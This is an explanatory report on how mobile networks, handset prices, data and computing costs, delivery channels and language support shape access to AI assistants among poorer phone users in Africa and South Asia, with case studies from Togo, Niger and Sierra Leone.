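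The masts are already in place, so the remaining obstacles are mostly money, equipment and rules. Operators earn nothing from sending warnings. European Union law required countries to set up phone-based public warnings by 2022, and ITU recommends that other governments require the use of mobile networks for warnings.

The benefits of warning systems are hard to measure. Disaster death rates are almost six times as high in countries with limited warning systems as in those with more comprehensive ones, according to the UN disaster-risk office's (UNDRR) page on its report *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025). But countries with good warning systems also tend to have stronger buildings and better hospitals, so warnings alone probably explain much less than the whole difference.

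### Emergency cash in Togo and Niger

After a disaster, people often need money as well as rescue. In April 2020 Togo launched Novissi, which paid people who had lost income because of the pandemic. Applicants dialled a USSD code and entered details from their voter card, and those who qualified got mobile money almost immediately. The first payments went mainly to informal workers around Lomé, the capital, whom the government could identify from the occupations listed in its voter register.

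Reaching the rural poor was harder because Togo had no up-to-date record of who they were. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) worked on a solution with the government and the charity GiveDirectly, described in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*. They first used satellite images to help identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons (small administrative areas). They then surveyed thousands of people by phone about their living standards and trained a model to predict poverty from how people used their phones, such as when they called and how much mobile money they received. The programme paid people in those cantons if the model estimated that they lived on less than $1.25 a day.

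The model missed about half of the people it was meant to find. A lottery would have missed 71%, because the budget covered only about 29% of people in the chosen cantons. The model wrongly excluded 4–21% fewer people than the government's other realistic options, such as paying everybody in the poorest areas. It wrongly excluded 9–35% more than methods that relied on a full register of households would have, but Togo had no such register.

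These error rates also leave out people without phones, because the survey was done by phone. Only about 65% of people in Togo owned a phone, although 85% of households had one. Novissi was a good way to pay people quickly when the alternative was to wait months for a household census. For a permanent programme, a government has time to visit people who are missing from phone records.

*Payment Mechanisms and Antipoverty Programs* (Aker, Boumnijel and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of payment methods in Niger. After a drought in 2009 and 2010, the charity Concern Worldwide gave women in poor households about $45 a month for five months. The researchers randomly assigned 96 villages to three groups. Women in the first group collected cash, those in the second collected cash and also got a free phone, and those in the third got the same kind of phone and received the money on it. Comparing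 the second and third groups separated the benefit of mobile payment from the benefit of owning a phone.

Households paid by mobile money had a 9–16% more varied diet than those paid in cash, and their children ate about a third of a meal more per day. Women saved time because they didn't have to travel to a distribution point and queue. They also seem to have gained more say over how to spend the money, perhaps because their husbands could not see when it arrived. Including the phones, the programme cost roughly $14 per recipient, compared with $13 for handing out cash. Without the phones it would have cost about $9, so paying by phone is most attractive where people already own one.

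### When the network fails

When a mobile network fails, people can lose calls, warnings and mobile money all at once. Many masts have batteries that last only a few hours in a power cut, after which they need a generator and fuel. Githinji reports that Kenyan ambulance dispatch centres lacked backup generators, so they could go offline while callers' phones still worked. In March 2019 Cyclone Idai brought down phone and power lines in Beira, a Mozambican city of about half a million people, cutting it off when residents most needed help.

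Some network failures cut internet access but leave many phone calls working. When several undersea cables off West Africa broke in March 2024, internet access collapsed in a number of countries, but many local calls still went through. People who lost internet access could not have reached an AI assistant running in a foreign data centre. Governments can also cut access, as Tanzania's did for several days around the October 2025 election. An internet shutdown would not necessarily stop m-mama, because it takes ordinary calls and its app can work offline, according to Vodafone Foundation.

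A government can also order operators to shut off all phone and internet service. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, some of which also affected phone calls. During the war in Tigray, which began in November 2020, Ethiopia's government kept most of the region without phone, internet or banking services for most of two years. The state phone company was still a monopoly when the war began, so customers had no other network to use.

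Competing networks do not always help, though. In February 2024, during Sudan's civil war, all three of the country's main networks went down. Volunteers in Khartoum had been using a banking app to receive donations and buy food, and many of their communal kitchens had to close.

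## Why a signal did not put everyone online

Calls, texts and mobile money menus work on almost any phone, but most AI tools need an internet connection, which far fewer people have. By the end of 2025, 4.8 billion people used mobile internet on their own device, according to GSMA. Another 3.1 billion lived within range of a mobile internet signal but did not use it (the usage gap), and about 300 million had no signal at all (the coverage gap). The number of users rose by 160 million in 2025, down from about 190 million in 2024.

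Africa has an especially wide usage gap. Networks cover 91% or 92% of Africans, depending on the source, but only about 28% use mobile internet. That leaves nearly a billion people with a signal they do not use, according to WeeTracker's *Mobile Coverage Reaches 91% Of Africans Yet 1 Billion Remain Offline* (2026). Africa's coverage gap shrank from 41% of the population in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while its usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Coverage therefore rose by 32 percentage points, but the share of people using mobile internet rose by only about 12.

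### How many people are really offline

The figure of 3.1 billion includes children and also seems to include people who go online with somebody else's phone. In 2024, 58% of the world's population used mobile internet on their own device, 38% were in the usage gap and 4% were in the coverage gap, according to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025). Beyond that 58%, another 9%, or roughly 730 million people, used a shared or borrowed device. Since the three groups already add up to 100%, most of these borrowers must be in the usage gap.

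Other counts are much lower. The UN estimates that 2.2 billion people were completely offline in 2025, according to *AI-driven chip shortage slowing efforts to get world online*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. GSMA (2026) reports that 810 million women and 595 million men in low- and middle-income countries do not use mobile internet. Their total, about 1.4 billion adults, is probably the best guide to how many potential users of an AI assistant are missing.

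About two-thirds of the people in the usage gap own no mobile phone of any kind. Many of them are presumably children, but the figure still weakens the idea that AI will spread through phones people already own. AI by voice call or text could work without a smartphone, but these people would still have to borrow a phone to use it.

### From owning a phone to using the internet

In 2024 GSMA surveyed adults in 15 LMICs face to face. The results show where people drop out between owning a phone and going online every day:

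| Share of adults | Own a phone | Know about mobile internet | Own an internet-enabled phone | Use mobile internet | Use it daily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Nigeria | 95% | 96% | 73% | 61% | 53% |
| Rural Nigeria | 90% | 78% | 39% | 28% | 23% |
| Rural Ethiopia | 70% | 55% | 26% | 15% | 6% |
| Rural Uganda | 87% | 72% | 53% | 26% | 15% |
| Rural Bangladesh | 76% | 80% | 54% | 30% | 28% |
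| Rural India | 78% | 67% | 49% | 47% | 45% |

In rural Nigeria, the biggest drop is between the number of people who know about mobile internet and the number who own a phone that can use it. Most of the other countries have the same pattern. GSMA concludes that getting internet-enabled phones to people who already know what the internet is may be the best way to bring more rural people and women online, because most people who own such a phone use it.

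People who want the internet are the ones who buy phones for it, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what everyone else would do with the same phone. Even some owners don't go online. In rural Uganda, 53% of adults own an internet-enabled phone and 26% use mobile internet, including those who borrow a phone, so at least half of the owners do not use it.

Whether people use the internet depends heavily on the type of phone they have. "Internet-enabled" phones include feature phones with a basic browser, which are slow and awkward to use online. In rural Bangladesh, 85% of smartphone owners use mobile internet, compared with 30% of all adults. In sub-Saharan Africa, as many as 60% of mobile internet users have a feature phone or a 3G smartphone, so even people who are online may struggle to run an AI app.

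### What keeps people offline

GSMA asked people who knew about mobile internet but did not use it what was stopping them. Across the countries surveyed, the most common main reason was the price of a handset, followed by a lack of literacy and digital skills. The survey did not ask this of people who had never heard of mobile internet, who made up 48% of adults in rural Rwanda. The answers are also self-reported, and it is probably easier to tell an interviewer that a phone costs too much than to admit being unable to read.

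**Handset prices.** At the end of 2025, an entry-level internet-enabled phone cost 44% of a month's income for the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries, and 76% for the poorest fifth in sub-Saharan Africa. GSMA bases these figures on the cheapest new phone that operators or shops sell, which may be a feature phone. It leaves out second-hand phones, so some people can buy a phone for less.

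The figure for sub-Saharan Africa was 87% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Basic mobile phone costs hold back Africa's connectivity, report says*. Phones may have become more affordable, but new income estimates could also explain some of the change. The GSMA once cut its figure for the average person in low- and middle-income countries from 17.9% of monthly income to 16%, mainly because the International Monetary Fund had revised its GDP data.

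Price cannot fully explain why some people with a signal are still offline. Kenyans bought phones in 2010 even though the cheapest one cost half the average monthly income. An internet-enabled phone now costs about 16% of average monthly income in a typical low- or middle-income country. Many people who still don't have one are much poorer than average, but some probably see less use for the internet than their parents saw for phone calls.

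**Skills and literacy.** GSMA groups reading and digital skills together, although people who cannot read need different help from people who lack digital skills. An AI assistant that listens and speaks could help someone who cannot read, but that person would still need to know how to open it, tell when it is wrong and avoid scams.

**Data prices.** GSMA measures affordability by dividing the price of the cheapest plan that provides 1, 5 or 20 gigabytes a month by average monthly income. The UN-backed target for 1 gigabyte is 2% of income, and 2024 was the first year in which most countries in every region met it. But if the poorest fifth's incomes are as far below average as the handset figures imply, a plan that costs 2% of the average income costs nearly 6% of theirs. Data prices matter most to people who are already online and want to use the internet more.

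Close to 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity at home. GSMA lists power among the things people need to get online but does not report lack of power as a separate barrier in its survey results, so we can't tell from them how many people it keeps offline.

Charging a phone may be a major expense. If a kiosk charges 20 cents to fill a battery, a feature phone charged twice a week costs about $1.70 a month to keep running. A smartphone charged daily costs $6, about three times what many customers of remote rural towers spend on phone service. A small solar panel would remove most of the charging cost, but people would have to buy the panel first.

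**Safety.** Worries about fraud, harassment and harmful content seem to matter more once people are online. Existing users, especially women, list them among the main reasons they don't use the internet more. Caution is reasonable for people who have already lost mobile money to fraud.

### The gap between women and men

Women in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet, according to GSMA, so if 50% of men used it, 44% of women would. The gap is 26% in sub-Saharan Africa and 25% in South Asia. Across LMICs, it tends to be two or three times as wide in rural areas as in urban areas.

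On average, women earn less and have had less schooling, so high prices and poor reading skills affect them more. But GSMA also found that women were less likely to use mobile internet than men with similar education, income, literacy and jobs. Cheaper phones would not help much in a family where a husband or father decides who may have one. Some women have not heard of mobile internet. In Uganda, 30% of women have not, compared with 19% of men.

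The gap in internet use between women and men is much narrower among people who own a smartphone. GSMA sensibly takes this as a reason to help more women buy one, but women who already own smartphones may also face fewer restrictions at home, which could partly explain the narrower gap.

### How AI data centres made cheap phones more expensive

Since late 2025, the growth of AI has made phones harder to afford. A phone needs DRAM memory chips to hold whatever it is working on and NAND memory chips to store apps and photos. AI data centres need huge amounts of both. They also use high-bandwidth memory, which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed next to the AI processors.

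Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the three biggest memory makers, earn higher margins from data centres than from phones. Their factory space is limited, so every wafer they use for high-bandwidth memory is one they cannot use for phone memory, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) by the market-research firm IDC. AI companies have also reserved chips years in advance. *Global Smartphone Market to Crash 12.6% in 2027* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that these long-term deals and committed AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity.

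Phone makers have had to compete for the memory that is left. By October 2026 memory cost about 350% more than a year earlier, and the price was still rising, though more slowly, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

Rising memory prices affect cheap phones most because memory makes up so much of their cost. Suppose the parts for a basic smartphone cost $60 in 2025, including $12 for memory. If nothing else changes, a 350% increase in memory prices raises the cost of the memory to $54 and the total to $102. Memory then makes up 53% of the total, up from 20%.

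Real phones have followed almost the same path. Memory's share of the cost of parts in a low-end phone has risen from 20% in the third quarter of 2025 to 54% now, according to Counterpoint Research figures that Baburajan cites. The share had already reached 43% early in 2026, according to Counterpoint's *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure*.

Apple and Samsung can secure memory 12 to 24 months in advance, and their expensive phones have bigger profit margins to absorb the cost. Companies such as Transsion make very little on each cheap phone, so they have to raise the price, reduce the memory or stop making the phone.

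### How many cheap phones will disappear?

Companies shipped 173 million smartphones costing less than $100 in 2025. Shipments in this group were almost 60% lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to IDC's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). Baburajan reports IDC's latest forecast that shipments of phones under $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. Part of that drop will be phones that are still sold but have moved into a higher price group, such as a model that goes from $180 to $210.

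*New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a forecast that total smartphone shipments will fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, the lowest number since 2012. The average price would rise by nearly 50%, to $682. Part of that rise would come from cheap phones leaving the market, so the price of a given phone would rise by less. IDC expects the big brands to raise their prices by 10–30%.

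IDC has repeatedly revised its forecast for smartphone shipments in 2026. In December 2025, its pessimistic scenario was a 5.2% fall. In February, *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026) forecast a 12.9% fall. IDC raised that to 16.7% in August and now expects 14%. Its February forecast for the Middle East and Africa was a steeper fall of 20.6%, according to Circuits Assembly's *Smartphone Shipments to Fall 13% in 2026 on Memory Shortage*.

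A fall in shipments does not mean an equal fall in the number of people online. About 1.2 billion smartphones were sold in 2024, but there were only around 200 million new mobile internet users, so most buyers were replacing a phone and could have kept the old one for longer. First-time users are worse off because they have no old phone to keep and often buy the cheapest models. The shortage began late in 2025, so it cannot explain much of that year's slowdown in new users. Its main effect on them should appear in the 2026 and 2027 figures.

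IDC's claim that "the era of the cheap smartphone has ended" seems too confident. Memory has a long history of shortages followed by gluts, and today's prices give manufacturers a strong reason to build more factories. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028. But even a temporary shortage could keep many people offline for another two or three years.

### What a $30 phone would do

GSMA has estimated how many people in the usage gap could afford an internet-enabled phone at different prices. It counts a phone as affordable if it costs no more than about 15–20% of monthly income. The cheapest internet-enabled phone cost about $54 in a typical low- or middle-income country in 2024.

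| Price of phone | People in the usage gap who could afford it |
|---|---|
| $50 | 750 million |
| $40 | 950 million |
| $30 | 1.6 billion |
| $20 | 2.2 billion |
| $10 | 2.7 billion |

Cutting the price of a phone from $50 to $40 would make little difference, but cutting it from $40 to $30 would make phones affordable for 640 million more people. According to GSMA's 2026 report, rising memory costs have made both the $30 and $20 phones unattainable for now.

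These are estimates of how many people could afford a phone, not how many would buy one and go online. The 1.6 billion people who could afford a $30 phone outnumber the 1.4 billion adults in LMICs who do not use mobile internet, so the estimate must include many children or people who already go online with a borrowed phone. A $30 phone would still help many people, but probably far fewer than 1.6 billion would come online because of it.

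GSMA represents mobile operators, which sell more data when phones get cheaper. GSMA wants chipmakers to supply cheaper parts and governments to cut taxes, neither of which would cost its members anything. Operators could cut data prices or improve weak signals themselves, and existing users often complain about slow or unreliable connections. This is a reason to be wary of the policy recommendations GSMA draws from the survey results, though it doesn't make the results themselves wrong.

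### Getting phones to more people

Satellite-to-phone services let compatible phones connect where there is no tower, so they mainly address lack of coverage, which is the smaller problem. Only 9% of Africans have no mobile internet signal, and a satellite doesn't help people who have a signal but no suitable phone. In August 2026 the operator Airtel and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite company, brought such a service to the Democratic Republic of Congo. The country is a good place to try it because it is vast and many villages are too small to pay for a tower. But everyone under the same satellite beam shares its limited capacity, so these services are better for messages than for video.

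**Tax cuts** are simpler. GSMA is urging governments to reduce taxes on cheap smartphones, according to *GSMA Urges Lower Smartphone Taxes* (2026) in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. South Africa has already removed a 9% luxury duty on phones costing less than 2,500 rand (about $140). A luxury tax was hard to justify on the cheapest phones. But removing 9% offsets only a small part of the memory shock, which raised the cost of parts by 70% in the earlier example. People replacing a cheap phone also get the tax cut, so the government gives up a lot of revenue for each new person online.

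**Refurbished phones** avoid the memory shortage because their chips already exist. A good three-year-old phone may also run apps better than a new one at the same price. But people in richer countries are keeping their phones longer because new phones cost more, so there may be fewer to refurbish just as more people want them. Buyers also risk getting a worn battery or a phone that no longer receives security updates. Governments could at least stop taxing second-hand imports as if they were new.

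Instalment plans are most useful to people who have a regular income but few savings. If payments were spread over a year, the cheapest phone would cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries a little under 4% of their monthly income, or just over 6% in sub-Saharan Africa, before interest. In 2020 Safaricom began offering 4G phones in Kenya for as little as 20 shillings (about 19 cents) a day after a deposit.

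Lenders can offer these plans to people with no credit history because software on the phone locks it if the customer misses a payment and unlocks it when the money arrives, usually by mobile money. The lender doesn't have to send anyone to collect the debt or take the phone back, which makes small loans worth offering.

Interest and unpaid loans still make a phone bought this way more expensive than one bought with cash, and the memory shortage means people have to borrow more. A customer who falls ill and misses a few payments may also find her phone locked just when she needs to ask relatives for money.

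## What it takes to get an AI answer to a cheap phone

Most AI assistants run in distant data centres, so a cheap phone only has to send a question and display or play the answer. The best evidence on how this works in a poor country comes from teachers in Sierra Leone, who paid almost nothing for a chatbot's replies because someone else paid for the computing.

### One question, there and back

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies theTeacher.AI, a chatbot that appears as a contact in WhatsApp. A teacher might ask it how to explain fractions to a class of 11-year-olds.

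1. She types the question in WhatsApp. Her phone sends it through the nearest mast, and she pays the operator for the data.
2. The message goes to Meta, which owns WhatsApp, and on to the chatbot's own server. The organisation that runs the chatbot pays for the server.
3. The server adds standing instructions, such as to use short, simple language and to remember that many schools have no technology. It then sends everything to OpenAI.
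4. OpenAI's computers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model writes a reply one token at a time. The chatbot's organisation pays for every token that goes in or comes out.
5. The reply travels back through Meta to her phone. She pays for a tiny amount of data. Since 1 October 2026, the chatbot's organisation has also had to pay Meta for delivering replies.

### What 469 teachers did with it

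In 2020 only 34% of Sierra Leone's secondary schools had electricity and 8% had internet access, but 86% of all schools were within range of a mobile network. In one group of surveyed teachers, 91% used WhatsApp every day and 3% searched the web every day for help with teaching.

The study covers 40,350 questions from 469 teachers and head teachers over 17 months. In about 69% of conversations, they asked for facts or explanations, and in 11% they asked for help planning lessons or writing tests. The typical teacher sent around three questions a month, while the most active tenth each sent at least 21.

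In the first month after training, 70% of teachers used the chatbot. By the 17th month only about 25% did, although only the earliest group had been enrolled that long. The figures also leave out 60 people who started on known training dates but never successfully sent a question after the first day. The logs probably miss some users too, because 40% of surveyed teachers said they had lent colleagues their phones to use the chatbot. The quarter who still used this free tool after a year and a half clearly found it useful, but few people who get a phone stop using it.

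Björkegren and colleagues recruited 25 teachers from around the world through an online survey platform to check the quality of the answers. Each rated responses to ten of the Sierra Leonean teachers' questions without knowing whether a response came from the chatbot or from the main text of a web page in the top five Google results. On a five-point scale, the chatbot scored higher by 1.23 points for relevance, 1.12 for helpfulness and 0.6 for correct information. Raters found inaccuracies in 10% of the chatbot's replies and 31% of the web pages.

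The test put the web at a disadvantage, because people who search can skip a bad result and open another. One page lost marks because it explained "affect" when the question was about "effect". The raters also probably knew little about Sierra Leone, so they could have missed mistakes about local matters. Still, most of the questions were about basic facts, which even an old model usually gets right. The researchers confirmed errors in at least three of the 100 chatbot replies, including a claim that English has no two-letter words.

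The results may not apply to other users. The teachers were used to judging information, had one to several hours of training, and could ask their questions in English. They did not have to pay for the computing, so their use is weak evidence of what they would have bought. Two of the study's co-authors built the chatbot and own shares in the company that developed it.

### Why a reply costs less than a web page

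Loading one of the web pages took an average of 2,499 kilobytes of data. A thousand pages therefore took about 2.38 gigabytes, and at Sierra Leone's price of $1.01 per gigabyte they cost $2.41. The average chatbot reply was 0.80 kilobytes, so the data for a thousand replies cost less than a tenth of a cent. Almost everything else was computing:

| Per thousand | Data, paid by the teacher | Computing, paid by the chatbot's organisation |
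|---|---|---|
| Web pages | $2.41 | None |
| AI replies at September 2022 prices | Less than $0.001 | $30.70 |
| AI replies at September 2023 prices | Less than $0.001 | $2.38 |
| AI replies at September 2024 prices | Less than $0.001 | $0.30 |

The study's finding that AI was 87% cheaper than web search is based on the 2024 price of GPT-4o mini, but the teachers' replies came from an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. At that model's 2023 price, a thousand replies cost almost exactly as much as a thousand web pages. Because the newer model is also better, the 87% figure is still a fair guide to what a similar service would cost.

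The 0.80 kilobytes include only the text of the reply, not the question or the extra data WhatsApp needs to deliver it. Even ten times as much data would cost less than a cent per thousand replies. The web figure is also too low for many searches, because it leaves out the page of search results and assumes the teacher opens only one result.

Three web pages a month would cost an individual teacher less than one cent, so time may matter more than money. On a slow connection of 50 kilobits per second, a 2,499-kilobyte page would take almost seven minutes to load, while the text of a chatbot reply would take a fraction of a second.

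A popular chatbot can be cheaper overall than a popular web page and still be harder to keep running, because its provider has to pay for the computing, whereas the web page's readers pay for their own data.

### The same answer at late-2026 prices

The study's costs imply that an average exchange used about 1,380 input tokens and 155 output tokens. Most of the input was the standing instructions, which the server sent twice to make it harder for users to override them. Sending them once would have cut the 2024 cost from $0.30 to $0.20 per thousand replies.

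In late 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed its cheapest model, gpt-6-luna, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and its most expensive, gpt-6-astra, at $10 and $50. A thousand exchanges like those in Sierra Leone would cost about 22 cents with gpt-6-luna and $21.55 with gpt-6-astra.

So a cheap answer costs only slightly less than it did in 2024, though it now comes from a much better model. Prices have not fallen steadily, either. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest version of its previous model, by about 80%, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Before the cut, a thousand of these exchanges would have cost roughly $2.30, nearly as much as the web pages. Google scheduled the price of its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, to double on 1 December 2026, with two smaller models due to follow in January, according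 to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). A charity that budgets on an introductory price could face higher costs than it planned for.

Short answers are also the cheapest for a model to produce. Many models can reason at length before they reply, and users pay for the tokens used in that reasoning even if they don't see them. OpenAI charges the same price per token however hard a model reasons, but more reasoning uses more tokens. An AI agent, which works through a task in many steps, uses even more because it often rereads its earlier work at each step.

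The table below compares the costs, assuming that a reasoned answer uses 5,000 extra output tokens, and that an agent makes ten web searches at one cent each and calls the model 20 times, with 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call.

| Cost of a thousand tasks | gpt-6-luna | gpt-6-astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer, as in Sierra Leone | $0.22 | $21.55 |
| Answer after long reasoning | $2.72 | $272 |
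| Agent task | $150 | $5,100 |

OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price to reread text it has recently processed, so developers can reduce the agent's bill. Even so, an agent task will usually cost hundreds of times as much as a short answer. At 15 cents each, 13 tasks a month would cost about as much as many rural customers spend on their phones. The Sierra Leonean result is therefore evidence that AI can provide facts and explanations cheaply, but much weaker evidence that people can get cheap access to the kind of AI that can do a day's office work.

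### Five ways to deliver an answer

Computing is often the smallest part of the cost of getting an AI answer to a cheap phone. The delivery method can affect the cost more, and it also determines who can use the service.

| Channel | Phone needed | Main costs | Main limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Smartphone with internet | Data for downloads and updates, computing | Old or full phones | ChatGPT |
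| WhatsApp chatbot | Phone that runs WhatsApp | Meta's fee, computing | Meta's rules | theTeacher.AI |
| Voice call | Any phone | Call time, speech processing | Misheard words | Ask Viamo Anything |
| Text message | Any phone | Every text sent | Short answers, reading | PROMPTS |
| Model on the phone | Smartphone with spare memory | Download, battery charging | Weaker answers | Fastagger |

**Apps** give users the most features, including photos and spoken conversation, but they need a fairly modern smartphone, which is getting harder for poor people to afford. Downloading a 100-megabyte app would cost about ten cents at Sierra Leone's data price, and updates would add to that. Once the app is installed, each text answer uses very little data.

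WhatsApp is already on many people's phones, and some operators sell cheap bundles that cover it but not the rest of the internet. Dawan Africa's *Who will actually pay for WhatsApp's new business fee* explains that the new fee for business replies is paid by the organisation behind the chatbot, not by ordinary users. Arise TV's *Meta to start charging businesses for WhatsApp customer service messages* (2026) reports that those replies had been free since November 2024.

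The fee varies by country or region, but it could easily exceed the computing cost. If it were half a cent, a thousand replies would cost $5 to deliver and 22 cents to generate. The first 1,000 replies each month are free, according to Gupshup's *October 2026* (2026). That would cover about 120 teachers if each asked 8.4 questions a month, the average in Sierra Leone, and each answer fit in one message.

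Meta also restricts AI on WhatsApp. Since January 2026, it has let other companies offer general-purpose assistants there only where the law forces it to. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists Brazil, Türkiye and a number of European countries, but none in Africa or South Asia. The European Commission (2026) has provisionally concluded that Meta was abusing a dominant position. A chatbot that answers only teachers' questions is not general-purpose and so seems to be allowed, though the rules could change again.

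**Voice calls** work on even the oldest feature phones and for people who cannot read. *AI for Africa* (Humeau and Deshpande, 2024) includes the example of Ask Viamo Anything, a service that brings AI to people without internet access. The caller speaks, software turns the speech into text, a model answers, and a synthetic voice reads out the reply. Either the caller or the service has to pay the operator for the call.

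The AI costs more too. OpenAI charges five cents a minute for its live voice model, plus the cost of any other models or tools it uses. One minute costs as much as about 230 short text answers from gpt-6-luna. Talking to it for ten minutes a week would cost about $2.17 a month, not counting the calls. A service could spend less by using separate software for each stage, since OpenAI's live transcription costs 1.7 cents a minute, but callers might wait longer for each reply.

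**Text messages** also reach any phone, but long answers are expensive to send. A single text holds 160 characters in the Latin alphabet, and the average reply in Sierra Leone would need about six texts. At the 2.25 to 5 cents a text that the health projects in Iraq and Kenya paid, sending one reply would cost 13.5 to 30 cents. Even if the answer were shortened to fit in one text, sending it would cost at least 100 times as much as writing it with gpt-6-luna. PROMPTS, the Kenyan service for mothers, uses AI to help sort and answer incoming texts. Paying for texts makes sense there because a timely answer could get a sick baby to a clinic.

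USSD avoids sending a separate text for each part of an answer, but a screen holds only about 180 characters and the session ends if the user takes too long. Those limits are fine for choosing a crop and a district from a menu, but they make it hard to have a conversation.

**A model on the phone** needs no connection once it is installed. Humeau and Deshpande describe Fastagger, a Kenyan company that develops machine learning for devices including cheaper smartphones. Software that does one narrow job, such as recognising a crop disease in a photo, can be small, but a general assistant needs much more memory. Even when heavily compressed, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) with a billion parameters takes about half a gigabyte, and a phone with two gigabytes of memory also has to run its operating system and other apps.

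Downloading a half-gigabyte model in Sierra Leone would cost about 50 cents, enough to pay for more than 2,000 short answers from gpt-6-luna. The average teacher in the study would take 23 years to ask that many questions. Saving money is a weak reason to choose such a small model, even if a shop avoids the data charge by loading it onto the phone before selling it. The better reason is that the model works where there is no signal, during a network failure or when the user has run out of credit.

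### Why some languages cost more

AI companies charge by the token. The software that splits text into tokens learned from a great deal of English text, so a common English word is usually one token. The software may break a word in Zulu or Amharic into several tokens, and the customer pays for each one.

In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured how many tokens 20 African languages require, mostly using translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokenizer, English averaged 1.22 tokens per word. Hausa took 1.35 times as many, Swahili 1.54 times and Zulu 2.26 times. Amharic, which has its own script, took 7.36 times as many. N'Ko, a script used for West African languages, took the most, at 8.92 times.

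These ratios compare tokens per word. Somide treats them as the extra cost of expressing the same meaning, but languages divide meaning into words differently. "I will come" is three words in English and one in Swahili, *nitakuja*. If a Zulu translation uses 30% fewer words than the English original, it costs about 1.6 times as much, not 2.26 times. The ratio understates the cost for languages that need more words than English. Amharic's ratio is so high that the language would almost certainly still cost much more than English if the comparison were by meaning.

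Better software can remove much of the problem. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 uses only 2.47 times as many tokens per word for Amharic as for English, apparently because its vocabulary includes more of the Amharic script.

The extra cost also matters less for short answers than for long documents. Somide calculates that a customer-service assistant handling a million queries a month, with 1,000 words in each direction, would cost $1.35 million a year in Amharic and $183,000 in English on a fairly expensive model. If gpt-6-luna splits Amharic into tokens as GPT-5 does, a thousand short replies like those in Sierra Leone would cost about 70 cents instead of 22, provided the instructions stayed in English, so bad answers are a bigger concern than cost for a service of that kind.

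### Text answers outside English

Somide compared 15 languages and found almost no relationship between the number of tokens a language needs and the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in that language. On average across three tests, the model scored 74% in Swahili, 59% in Amharic and only 37% in Wolof, although Wolof needs few tokens. The likely reason is that models have had little Wolof to learn from.

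More recent models do better, but English still has an advantage. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% in English and 83% in African languages on a test of general knowledge. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) also found consistently better results in English across the models it covers. Gemini 2.0 identified the topic of a text about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. But models were much worse at translating into African languages, which is closer to what an assistant must do when it writes an answer.

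Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents in English and ten other languages. Claude 4.7 Opus scored 14 points lower outside English when it had one attempt, and 9 points lower when only one of three attempts had to succeed. That difference matters to someone paying for each attempt. Qwen 3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller open-weight model that is still far too big for a cheap phone, scored 18 points lower outside English even with three attempts. These are averages across the ten languages, so scores in a language with little online text could be much lower.

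### When the software mishears

A voice service is useful only if the software understands what people say. Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested several systems on unscripted speech. The table shows the results for two of them beside Somide's figures for text.

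| Language | Tokens per word, English = 1 | GPT-4o accuracy in text | Speech errors, Gemini 3 Flash | Speech errors, Sahara-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.54 | 74% | 8% | 7% |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 69% | 27% | 28% |
| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 64% | 17% | 7% |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 64% | 30% | 27% |
| Amharic | 7.36 | 59% | 25% | 25% |
| Akan (Twi) | 1.57 | 42% | 46% | 31% |

Swahili does well on every measure in the table, so a successful pilot in Kenya or Tanzania may be weak evidence that a similar service would work for Akan speakers in Ghana. Fulani, spoken across much of West Africa, had an error rate of 73% with Gemini 3 Flash and 35% with Sahara-v2.

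Sahara-v2 had the lowest average error rate, 24%, compared with 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. Awobade and colleagues work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. They looked for faulty recordings by checking those on which their best-performing model did unusually badly. People listened to these recordings before removing any, but the method could still have favoured Sahara-v2. Even so, its lead in Kinyarwanda and Fulani is large enough that training on African speech probably helps.

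Free software has similar problems. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 openly available speech models on 39 African languages. The most accurate model by the paper's main measure, from Meta's Omnilingual family, got 34% of words wrong in a typical language but only 9% of characters. Many of the mistakes were therefore small misspellings, which an AI assistant can often still interpret correctly. But a single letter sometimes changes the meaning, as in Swahili, where *nitakuja* means "I will come" and *sitakuja* means "I will not come".

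More accurate transcription also takes more computing. On the same powerful data-centre chip, the most accurate model took about eight seconds to transcribe a minute of speech. The smallest in the family took about a tenth of a second but got 54% of words wrong.

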